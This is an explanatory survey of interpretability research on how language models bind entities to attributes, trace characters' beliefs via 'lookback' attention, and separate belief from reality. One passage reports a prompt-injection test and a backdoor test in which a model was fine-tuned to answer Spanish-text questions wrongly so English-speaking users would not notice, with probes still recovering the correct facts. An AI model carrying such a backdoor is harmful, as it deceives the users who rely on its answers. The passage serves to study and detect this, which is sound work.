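Z is an activation, and Δ_E and Δ_A are the differences between the second and first binding vectors. The binding strength F(x, y) is the probability the model gives to the right country, averaged over questions about both people and over 20 texts. When x and y are zero, F is 0.5, which is chance. Changing the names alone should not raise F, because the model still can't tell the two countries apart. F should rise only if the model treats x and y as a matching pair.

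If F is approximately 0.5 + xᵀHy, its mixed second derivative gives the entries of H:

H_ij = ∂²F / ∂x_i ∂y_j

Suppose activations had two dimensions and F were 0.5 + 0.1x₁y₁. With x = (1, 0), F would be 0.6 for y = (1, 0), 0.5 for y = (0, 1), and 0.4 for y = (−1, 0). The last value is below 0.5 because the model would prefer the wrong country. The only nonzero entry of H would be H₁₁ = 0.1, so only the first dimension would matter for binding.

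In Tulu, H has 5,120 rows and columns. A singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, sorts its directions by strength. The columns of U are directions for names, the columns of V are the corresponding directions for attributes, and the diagonal matrix S contains the strengths. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions and defined the similarity of tokens s and t as

d(s, t) = Z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z_t

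with activations from layer 15. The formula uses U for both tokens because they believe that a name and its attribute have the same binding vector around that layer and that the two vectors diverge later.

To test the subspace, they swapped its contents between two names, or between two countries, in texts with three name-country pairs. The 50 directions were enough to swap the bindings of any two pairs, although H came from texts with only two. Random subspaces of every size failed. Distributed alignment search, trained on two pairs, found subspaces that swapped the first and second pairs but not the second and third. For the second and third, the 50 directions also worked better than a plane computed from the binding vectors of all three pairs.

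However, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. Directions unrelated to binding could cause this, since they add noise to a similarity score even though exchanging them does no harm. Feng and colleagues say the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

### Stories, Spanish and misleading conditions

Feng and colleagues built the word probes from template sentences. For harder tests, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite the sentences as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They compared the probes with prompting, in which they asked the model for each fact in turn and allowed only answers from the relevant list of words.

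The table gives two scores. The Jaccard index is the number of propositions in both the output and the truth, divided by the number in either. If five of six propositions are right and the sixth names the wrong person, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The other score is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct propositions and nothing else.

| Text | Jaccard, prompting | Jaccard, probes | All right, prompting | All right, probes |
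|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Templates, prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 | 7% | 98% |
| Stories, prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish, prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

Many of the errors in stories and Spanish texts come from failing to recognise words rather than failing to bind them. The food probe, for example, found exactly the right foods in 85% of stories and 58% of Spanish texts. If the four probes made errors independently, all of them would be right in about 68% of stories and 35% of Spanish texts, which limits how often the full set of propositions can be right.

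In the prompt injection test, an added instruction told the model to give opposite answers. This made its prompted answers less accurate but hardly changed the propositions that the probes recovered from its activations. In the backdoor test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, which English-speaking users would be unlikely to notice. The probes still recovered most propositions, though fewer than before.

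Token order helps explain these results. The probes use activations from the text, which comes before the question, so errors that arise only while the model processes the question cannot affect them. The injected instruction came before the text and could have changed how the model represented it, but apparently had very little effect. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which may be why the probes lost some accuracy in the backdoor test.

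Feng and colleagues tested for gender bias using texts that give the genders of two people with different occupations, sometimes against the stereotype, such as a female CEO and a male nurse. They prompted the model for the CEO's gender and, separately, used the probe to compare how similar "CEO" was to "female" and to "male". Both methods were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell less. The researchers conclude that bias affects both how the model binds the words and how it answers afterwards.

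Dai and colleagues later repeated this test with their own method, which uses partial least squares to predict the person's index from the activation at the gender word. They estimated the earlier values from bar charts.

| Text | Prompting | Hessian method | Index prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotype | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Dai and colleagues trained their method on the same template with different entities, whereas the Hessian comes from sentences about where people live. The closer match between training and test may account for some of the improvement.

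### What the propositions can express

Propositional probes can output only the 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations on their lists. They infer the relation from the type of word, so a larger system would also need something like the relation index that Dai and colleagues found.

The binding subspace also captures some information about order. Feng and colleagues tested texts that introduce two friends, Alice and Bob, and then give the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". Matching names to countries by order would always be wrong here, and choosing a person at random for each country would be right 25% of the time. The probes were right 44% of the time. In most of their errors, they gave both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76%. The probes did well in four other arrangements, including one in which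 the second country came before the second name. Long descriptions between a name and its country did not reduce accuracy.

### Wrong answers with a readable binding

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied errors that models make without deliberate interference such as prompt injection or backdoors. They call an error legible if a probe can recover the right binding from the activations.

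In each trial, the prompt pairs K = 8 entities with eight obligations, which are single action words. The pairs are followed by D = 64 random vocabulary tokens, which serve as interference, and then by a question about one entity's obligation. The model's answer is whichever of 25 possible obligations has the highest logit. The pairings change at random from trial to trial, so the model cannot infer them from its training.

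The probe is a linear classifier that predicts the obligation from the activation at the last token of the question. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. They ran 600 trials for each model with each of three random seeds, using 200 to fit the probe, 200 to choose the layer and 200 to test the probe.

Two models made too few errors for a reliable estimate. On average across the other 14, the probe identified the right obligation in 32% of the trials that the model got wrong. Guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 to 30 percentage points, but models varied widely. The probe was right in 65% of these trials for OPT-1.3B and 64% for Pythia-1.4B, but only 14% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 8% for Pythia-410M. In most models, the probe failed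 to identify the right obligation in most of these trials.

When models that did better on the task answered incorrectly, the correct binding tended to be easier to read from their activations. In a separate implementation with four pairs and no interference, readout accuracy was 47% to 80% across eight models, compared with 25% for guessing. On Pythia-1.4B, the advantage nearly disappeared when a later instruction replaced an obligation, or when an obligation applied only within part of the prompt.

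### Detecting and repairing errors

A probe that is often right when the model is wrong could help detect the model's errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if the probe and the model disagreed. If the probe is 90% confident in "paint", the score is 0.9 when the model answers "paint" and −0.9 when it answers anything else.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The signed score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's at detecting wrong answers. This makes sense because the probe can be confidently right about a trial that the model gets wrong.

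The signed score's practical advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because it beat predictive entropy, which needs no probe, by only 0.025 (confidence interval −0.025 to 0.078). Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

To repair errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the activation h at the end of the question by

h* = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ (μ_c − μ_e) / ‖μ_c − μ_e‖

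The model's answer is e, the probe's answer is c, and μ is the average activation for questions with a given answer. When e and c agree, the activation stays unchanged. Otherwise, the added vector is half as long as the activation. These trials had six pairs and 256 tokens of interference.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | With a random direction | With the right answer as target |
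|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

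Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. The gains are net of cases where the model had been right and the edit made it wrong because the probe was wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit changed 36% of the right answers to wrong ones. The last column shows the share of errors the edit would repair with a perfect probe, which always aims it at the right answer. For DeepSeek-Coder, that share is only 18%, so changing the activation at that layer has little influence on the model's answer.

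A second kind of repair changes the prompt by restating the probe's choice before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points across six models, while restating a wrong obligation in the same format lowered it by 10. But restating the probe's choice lowered accuracy by 5 points for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94% of the time.

Errors are not necessarily easier to repair when the correct answer can be read from the model's activations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of hallucinated answers, reports that one type of edit recovered 74% to 90% of such errors, depending on the model, and 83% to 92% of all errors.

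### Whether the probe finds the answer itself

A probe can be accurate because it has learned to solve the task itself, even if the model has not. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same type of probe on random labels, which only the probe can learn, and subtracting that probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A large difference, or high selectivity, makes it more likely that the activations supply the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this check as the remedy.

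The two binding studies rely on other controls. Feng and colleagues derived the binding subspace from the model's answers about names and countries, not from the correct propositions for their test texts, and then used it unchanged for occupations and foods. When they replaced it with a random 50-dimensional subspace, the Jaccard index on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. A score of 0.33 corresponds to getting three of six pairings right, since the output and the truth then share three of nine distinct propositions. The pairing information therefore comes from the subspace, not from the word probes.

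However, the lookup procedure always assigns an attribute to some name, even if the model has not bound it to anyone. A decoded proposition therefore shows which name fits best, but doesn't establish that the model bound the attribute to it.

Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight entities in turn. A probe that only named a word from the list, or the most recent one, would be right one time in eight. Their probe beat this in 15 of 16 models, by an average of 37 percentage points. This control includes questions the models answered correctly, so it does not by itself show that the probe's answer depends on which entity the question asks about when the model is wrong.

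No probe can recover a random pairing that is missing from the activation. The remaining possibility is that the activation contains the whole list of pairs and the probe picks out the right one. A linear probe has little capacity for this, because it scores each obligation with a weighted sum whose weights are the same for every list and question.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) applied the same kind of edit to Pythia-1.4B checkpoints. After 8,000 training steps, aiming the edit at the right answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while aiming it at the probe's answer repaired only 56. The edit can therefore produce a right answer that the probe failed to read, so a successful repair does not show that the probe read the right answer. By the end of training, the figures were 241 and 174 of 271 errors.

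The choice of baseline also matters when judging a probe's accuracy. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set one key to "apple" and, after a long filler, another key to "banana", then asked for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time. They compare this with a chance level of about 2%, based on all the words that could appear across prompts. But each prompt contains only two values, so a probe that detected only which words were present could guess between them and be right half the time. A probe that also detected which word came first could find the right one without any binding information.

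Even if a probe truly reads the binding, the model's logits may contain the same information. The model reports only the word with the highest logit, but the other logits may also help reveal the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two possible answers, A and B. The logit for A is always 0, and the logit for B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, but the right answer can be determined from the logit for B.

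They tested this on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B with two decoders, one using the final activation and the other using only the logits of the 25 obligations. When the model answered incorrectly, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%. Log loss, a more sensitive measure, showed no detectable difference between them. The probe in *Legible Failures* used layers near the middle of this model, so this comparison does not cover information that is readable there but no longer at the end. The comparison could also have missed a real difference, because there were only 20 training examples per obligation and the test prompt was worded differently from the training prompts.

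## How attention retrieves a character's belief

Probes and patches can show that a token contains a binding, but the model must still use that binding to produce the right word at the end of the prompt. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in short stories about what two characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They conclude that the model finds "coffee" by twice performing a kind of attention operation they call a lookback.

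### A reference in two places

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information, the reference, to two tokens. The copy on the earlier token is called the address, and the copy on the later token is called the pointer. The earlier token also holds the payload, which is information the model may need later. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer. This query matches the key computed from the address because the pointer and address are copies of the same reference. The head then copies the payload to the later token, much as a computer program follows a pointer to a place in memory and reads the value there.

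Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this arrangement. A model processes a story before the question, so it can't yet determine which details will matter. If it puts an address beside each detail, it can leave the detail in place and fetch it only when a question requires it.

An induction head also finds an earlier token by matching. To predict "Smith" after a second "John", it matches the new "John" with a copy of the first "John" stored at "Smith". The model makes only that one copy, because the text supplies the second "John", whereas in a lookback the model makes both of the copies that are matched. The match can therefore link two tokens that don't name Carla, such as "coffee" and the colon at the end of the prompt, and the reference can be an order number that appears nowhere in the text.

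Four of the researchers also worked on *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, the 2024 study of the boxes task. According to their project page, that study had already found a step similar to the second lookback, which fetches the word.

### Stories about bottles and cups

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset that Prakash and colleagues built for this purpose (ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want). Each story has two characters, two objects and two states (drinks, in the restaurant stories), drawn from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. Three templates state whether the characters can see each other's actions, and one does not.

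The instructions at the start of the prompt state that a character forms a belief only by acting or by seeing someone else act, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the object. In the story about Bob and Carla, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is therefore "unknown".

A patching experiment needs a second story that differs from the first in one chosen respect and still makes sense. Existing theory-of-mind tests rarely allow this. In one story from the BigToM benchmark, for example, someone opens a gate and releases water. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

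The main model is Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It answered 95.7% of questions correctly when the story didn't mention visibility and 99% when it did. Prakash and colleagues left out the stories the model got wrong, then ran each experiment on 80 pairs of prompts. Even if an experiment succeeds on all 80 pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%.

The model makes few errors at these accuracies, so leaving them out probably doesn't distort the results for the simple stories. But it means the experiments describe only how the model reaches correct answers. A wrong answer could come from a wrong pointer, a poor match or some other process.

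### From the question to the drink

The researchers first patched activations to trace where information travels, without identifying what that information is. When the story is about Maggy instead of Bob, the model answers a question about Bob with "unknown". The researchers patched in activations from the story with Bob to find the tokens and layers where this changed the answer to "beer". Information about the character and the object moved from the story to the question and then to the final token. Information about the drink stayed on its own token until the later layers, then moved directly to the final token and replaced the information about the character and object there.

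To explain this pattern, Prakash and colleagues proposed a causal model based on the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues discovered. Bob, the bottle and the beer each have ID 1 within their category, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each have ID 2. The model finds the ID of the right drink (the binding lookback) and then the word for that drink (the answer lookback). The table shows what each token holds when the question is about Carla and the cup.

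| | Held at "beer" | Held at "coffee" | Held at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Address: character 1, object 1. Payload: drink 1 | Address: character 2, object 2. Payload: drink 2 | Pointer: character 2, object 2 |
| Answer lookback | Address: drink 1. Payload: "beer" | Address: drink 2. Payload: "coffee" | Pointer: drink 2 |

In the binding lookback, the pointer "character 2, object 2" matches the address at "coffee", and the final token receives the payload "drink 2". In the answer lookback, this payload is the pointer. It matches at "coffee" again, and the final token receives the word itself.

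The arrangement depends on word order. Attention can bring the character's and the object's numbers to the drink's token because the drink comes after both. In the boxes prompt, the object's token could not hold a copy of the box's number because the object comes before the label.

### An answer from neither prompt

To test the answer lookback, Prakash and colleagues patched the final token one layer at a time. The order of events in the source story is reversed and the drinks are new:

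| | First event | Second event | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with coffee | coffee |
| Source | Carla fills the cup with tea | Bob fills the bottle with water | tea |

If the patched activation already contains the word, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it contains only the pointer, the answer should change to "beer", because the pointer refers to drink 1 in the source story and drink 1 in the target story is beer. "Beer" is the wrong answer to the target prompt and doesn't occur in the source prompt.

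Patches at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. The researchers conclude that the final token holds a pointer to the drink at layers 34 to 52 and that the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

The change to "beer" is strong evidence because it rules out the simplest alternative explanations. The patch can't have carried the word "beer", since the source run never contained it. If the activation had no influence on the choice, the answer would have stayed "coffee". General damage to the activation might have caused errors, but there is no reason it would so reliably produce the other drink in the story.

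However, the story contains only two drinks, so any patch that turned the model away from "coffee" might lead it to "beer". With three drinks, a pointer has to specify which of the other two is the answer. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three objects and three states, and found the same two lookbacks.

The patch also doesn't show which number the pointer contains. The first character always fills the first object with the first drink, so the final token would have produced "beer" whether it held "drink 1" or still held "character 1, object 1". The case for two separate lookbacks therefore depends on patches at other tokens.

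### Changing addresses and pointers

To test the binding lookback, the researchers swapped the order of the story's two sentences but kept the names, objects and drinks. The right answer is "coffee" in both versions. They then replaced the activation at "beer" in the original story with the one at "beer" in the reordered story, and did the same for "coffee".

These patches leave each word in place but change its character and object numbers. "Beer" gets the address "character 2, object 2", because Bob and the bottle come second in the reversed story. In the target story, Carla and the cup are still second, so the model should answer a question about them with "beer". The effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38. In earlier layers, the activations at the drink words did not yet seem to contain the addresses, and patching them didn't produce the predicted change.

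It is less clear why the effect weakens after layer 38. According to the researchers, the drink tokens also hold the addresses for the answer lookback, which the model doesn't use until layers 52 to 56. A patch at layer 45 would come too late for the binding lookback, but it should still change those addresses, so the final token's query for drink 2 would match the address at "beer". If the patch no longer works at layer 45, the answer lookback may use something other than the ordering ID at the drink token.

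Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. The researchers patched the characters and objects in the story so that Carla and the cup had number 1, and Bob and the bottle had number 2. If the model copies these numbers to both the drinks and the question, the address and the pointer will change together and still match, so the answer should remain "coffee".

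The result matched this prediction. The researchers then froze the activations at the drinks, so that the addresses kept their original numbers and only the pointer changed. The pointer "character 1, object 1" now matched the address at "beer", and the model answered "beer" when the patch covered layers up to a limit between 20 and 34. The two results together are hard to explain if the model uses the numbers in only one place.

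To form the pointer, the model assigns a number to the character and another to the object in the question, then moves both numbers to the final token. Prakash and colleagues tested the numbers separately, using questions whose answer was "unknown", such as what Bob believes the cup contains. In this example, the pointer is "character 1, object 2", which matches neither drink. Changing only the character's number or only the object's made the model name a drink, so the match seems to require both numbers.

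It remains unclear how a failed match leads to "unknown". Attention weights always sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no address matches the pointer. The pseudocode for the causal model covers only the two cases in which an address matches the pointer.

### The size of the subspaces

Each of these patches can replace the whole activation or only the part in a chosen subspace. To find the subspace for each variable, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, a method that learns which directions to keep. They collected 500 activations at the relevant token and computed their singular vectors, perpendicular directions that together account for all the variation in the sample. Each singular vector v_i got a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, which set how much of the activation along v_i the patch replaced.

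Training adjusted the mask values on 80 pairs of prompts to minimise

loss = −(logit of the expected answer) + λ Σ m_i

The first term rewards patches that produce the answer the causal model predicts, such as "beer" for the answer pointer. The second adds a penalty λ for each direction the patch uses. If λ were 0.1, training would favor keeping a direction that raised the logit by 0.3 but dropping one that raised it by only 0.05. After training, the researchers rounded each mask value to 0 or 1. The number of ones is the rank of the subspace.

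The table gives the ranks from the first version of the paper. Activations in Llama-3-70B have 8,192 dimensions.

| Information | Tokens | Layers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of characters and objects | Characters and objects in the story | 20–34 | 167 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | Drinks in the story | 33–38 | 14 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Final token | 34–52 | 9 |
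| Word that answers the question | Final token | After 56 | 30 |

At the final token, patching only the subspace had the same effect as patching the whole activation, for both the pointer and the word.

The ranks only approximate how much space each variable takes up. A higher λ would give smaller subspaces. The mask must also either keep or drop each singular vector, so if the relevant direction lies between two of them, it has to keep both. Distributed alignment search could rotate the axes and use a single direction. An order number in these stories has only two possible values, which a single direction could represent, so the 167 directions for characters and objects probably include other information.

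### Evidence from attention heads

The patches change the residual stream, not attention. To link the subspaces to particular heads, Prakash and colleagues examined the model's weights. They scaled the columns of each layer's query matrix to length 1, projected the matrix onto the subspace of the answer pointer and measured the size of the result for each head. A large result means the head's queries depend strongly on the pointer. The heads with the largest results were in later layers, as were the heads whose value matrices aligned best with the subspace of the answer word. Their location fits the timing of the answer lookback, but the analysis only shows which heads can read the pointer.

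In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) intervened directly on the queries, also in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, but Alice would still look for it on Elm Avenue. In the other version, she sees the move and would go to Juniper Lane.

They averaged the difference between the two versions at the final token, then added it to or subtracted it from new prompts just before layer 42. They then measured the attention of 26 heads in layers 42 to 46 that help retrieve the answer. When Alice had missed the move, these heads attended mainly to the old location, and subtracting the difference shifted their attention to the current one. When she had seen the move, adding the difference shifted their attention to the old location.

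Copying only the altered queries into an otherwise unchanged run shifted the model's preference in the same direction, but by less. Restoring the original queries in the altered run moved the preference back. So the change at the final token affects the answer partly by changing where these heads attend, as expected under the lookback account.

Sahin and colleagues point out that with only two locations, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a general bias in the queries. They propose that their signal determines whether the heads fetch the old or the current value, and that a lookback then finds the right token. A better test would use three or more locations, or give Alice and Bob separate beliefs.

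### When one character sees another

If Carla can see what Bob does, she also knows what is in his bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third operation, the visibility lookback. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom, and this ID represents the relation between the observing and observed characters. One copy of the ID stays on that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When the two match, the question tokens receive a payload of information about the observed character.

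In the target story for this experiment, Carla fills a cup with beer and Bob fills a bottle with coffee. Neither can see the other, so when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "unknown". The source story replaces beer with tea and coffee with water, and Carla can see Bob's actions, so the answer there is "water". If a patch transfers only the fact that Carla can see Bob, the model should answer "coffee", which again is not the answer to either original prompt.

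The researchers patched the visibility sentences, the question and the answer tokens after it, or all of these together:

| Patched tokens | Layers at which the answer becomes "coffee" |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

At layers 24 to 31, patching worked only when it covered both the visibility sentences and the question. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between address and pointer. By layer 24, the question already holds its own copy of the visibility ID, which serves as the pointer, while the address remains in the visibility sentences. Patching only one of the two therefore leaves them mismatched. After layer 31, the payload has already reached the question, so patching the question alone is enough.

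This evidence is weaker than that for the answer lookback. The combined patch replaces everything after the story, so it would work regardless of how the model transferred the visibility information. The gap could also arise without any matching if the information moved to the question gradually over several layers and neither place held enough of it during the transfer.

The payload's content is also uncertain. The researchers suspect that it is the observed character's ordering ID. If the question about Carla and the bottle received Bob's ordering ID, the pointer could become "character 2, object 2" and match the drink in Bob's bottle. But in a two-character story, Carla can observe only one other person, so the payload might just as well represent "the other character" or "everything in the story".

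The researchers blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored that attention one layer at a time. Blocking attention to the sentence about the observed character's action, the first visibility sentence or both made the patch less effective. The effect persisted when attention was possible only after layer 15, when the characters already have their numbers. The second visibility sentence therefore seems to gather something besides those numbers, but the experiment doesn't identify what it is.

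### Other models and less uniform stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found evidence of the same lookbacks. To limit compute, they patched only whole activations in these models, so the results don't show that either model keeps the variables in low-rank subspaces.

They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, whose stories are less uniform. In one pair of prompts, the right answer for the target story is "almond milk", its second state, and the right answer for the source story is "thrilling plot", its first state. Patching the final token at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in the target story. After layer 59, the same patch made it answer "thrilling plot". These ranges are close to those in CausalToM, although the target and source stories are unrelated.

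The visibility experiment produced a similar pattern on BigToM. Patching the sentence about what the character sees worked up to layer 17, patching the question worked after layer 26, and patching both worked at all layers. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary because the benchmark doesn't allow the full set of experiments.

The subspaces did not carry over between CausalToM and BigToM. At the final token, the order number of the correct state occupied significantly different directions in the two datasets. Zhou's vectors for the order of facts worked almost equally well for foods, pets and cities, but those lists all had the same simple form. A monitor that searched only the CausalToM subspace for the pointer could miss it in another kind of story, even if the model still used a lookback.

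Tang and colleagues suspect that models also use a similar lookback to retrieve an object after an instruction to put it in a box. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes another way to retrieve a bound entity, in which the pointer refers directly to that entity.

With three characters, objects and states, all three models in the study answered the questions successfully when the story didn't mention visibility, but none answered reliably when it was mentioned. The researchers therefore could not test whether the visibility lookback works when there is more than one person a character might observe. Such a test could also have identified the lookback's payload.

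In *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, a set of slides on the study, Prakash and colleagues conclude that models appear to follow a coherent algorithm instead of relying on memorisation. For the tested stories, the answers that belong to neither prompt support this, because a memorised answer would not change with the order number. But a model can apply an algorithm to a familiar template and still fail on other kinds of story. Sahin and colleagues cite experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects in varied sequences. On stories selected to be difficult, Llama-3.1-70B, which is closely related to the main model here, got none right.

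CausalToM also contains no false beliefs. Each character fills one container, and its contents never change afterwards. A character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so whenever the correct answer is a drink, the container holds that drink. BigToM includes false beliefs, but the evidence from it is preliminary. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examines how a model selects between what a character believes and what is true. The paper suggests that this selection may be close to the pointer side of a lookback, but notes that confirming this would require intervening on queries and keys.

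## How a model keeps belief apart from reality

In a false-belief story, the right answer depends on whether the question is about a character's belief or about reality. For example, a story might read, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" when asked what color it actually is.

A model could keep the two colours separate in two ways. It could represent believed colours along one set of directions and true colours along another, much as Bogdan and Lindsey's slots use different directions for the traits of the current and the previous entity. Or it could represent all colours along the same directions and use a separate signal to select which one to report. Patching can distinguish these designs. If believed and true colours have separate directions, patching the directions that control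 the answer about Anna should have little effect on the answer about the cup. If they share directions, patching along those directions should change either answer, and patching the selection signal should switch the answer between "blue" and "red" without changing the represented colours.

### Early probes for two points of view

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) provided early evidence by probing two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B, on stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, either in front of her or without her seeing, and a statement about the pitcher's contents follows. For every attention head, two linear probes were trained on the head's output at the last token. One predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted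 whether Noor would believe it.

Linear probes on many of Mistral's attention heads accurately predicted whether a statement was true. When predicting whether Noor believed it, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Noor believes a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she didn't, so predicting her belief requires both the statement's truth and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe that had these two facts only as separate signals could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The better heads had therefore probably combined them already, though their margin over 75% is narrow.

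Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads towards "true for the character but false in reality". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions but fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, so the steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

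*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar heads in models that also process images. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues later found that such representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. But these probes evaluate a finished statement, so they don't show whether a model represents the milk in the pitcher and the milk Noor expects along different directions.

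### A shared slot for values

Steele, Wen and Han studied this question in July 2026 in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their texts resembled the one about Anna's cup, with the two sentences in random order, and ended with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". The main models were the base versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Base models tended to repeat the colour mentioned last, so each prompt began with a few solved examples in other wordings. With these examples, the three models answered correctly 90% to 98% of the time about belief and 97% to 100% of the time about reality.

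The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a low-rank subspace at the colour word. Patching this subspace from a text with another colour changed the answer about Anna's belief to that colour. They then tested the same subspace on questions about reality, and tested a subspace learned from reality questions on questions about belief. On average, the subspaces kept 95% of their effect in Qwen, 89% in Mistral and 87% in OLMo when the type of question changed. Random subspaces had an effect of about 3%. The results were similar at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen2.5-14B when the texts described materials instead of colours.

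Steele, Wen and Han conclude that the model writes both values into a generic value slot, which doesn't mark them as belief or reality. The slot is a set of directions that the two values share, while "blue" and "red" stay on their own tokens. This also suggests a more modest reading, in which the subspace simply represents which colour word is at a token. Such a subspace would transfer between the two questions equally well.

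In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the activation at a colour word identified whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. That information lies outside the directions that control the colour in the answer.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

The text about Anna states her belief. In other texts the model has to infer a belief. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The researchers trained one subspace of eight directions on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones. In base models, each subspace had 74% to 97% as much effect on the other kind of belief as on the kind it was trained on. About three directions in the two subspaces roughly coincided. Transfer was less symmetrical in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the stated-belief subspace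 had only 47% as much effect on inferred beliefs as on stated ones, compared with 89% for the inferred-belief subspace applied to stated beliefs.

Inferred and stated beliefs depend on different parts of the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol sees, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about who sees whom left a stated belief unchanged in every case in the Qwen models and in 95% of cases in Mistral. The researchers therefore propose that an inferred belief reaches the value slot through a lookback that depends on what the character saw, while a stated belief enters the slot directly.

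This experiment changed only the text, so it doesn't locate either route inside the model. It also doesn't rule out every kind of lookback for stated beliefs. At the final token, the model must still retrieve "blue" from earlier in the prompt, a step that Prakash and colleagues attribute to the answer lookback. When the prompt states the belief, the model can skip only the step that establishes what the character saw.

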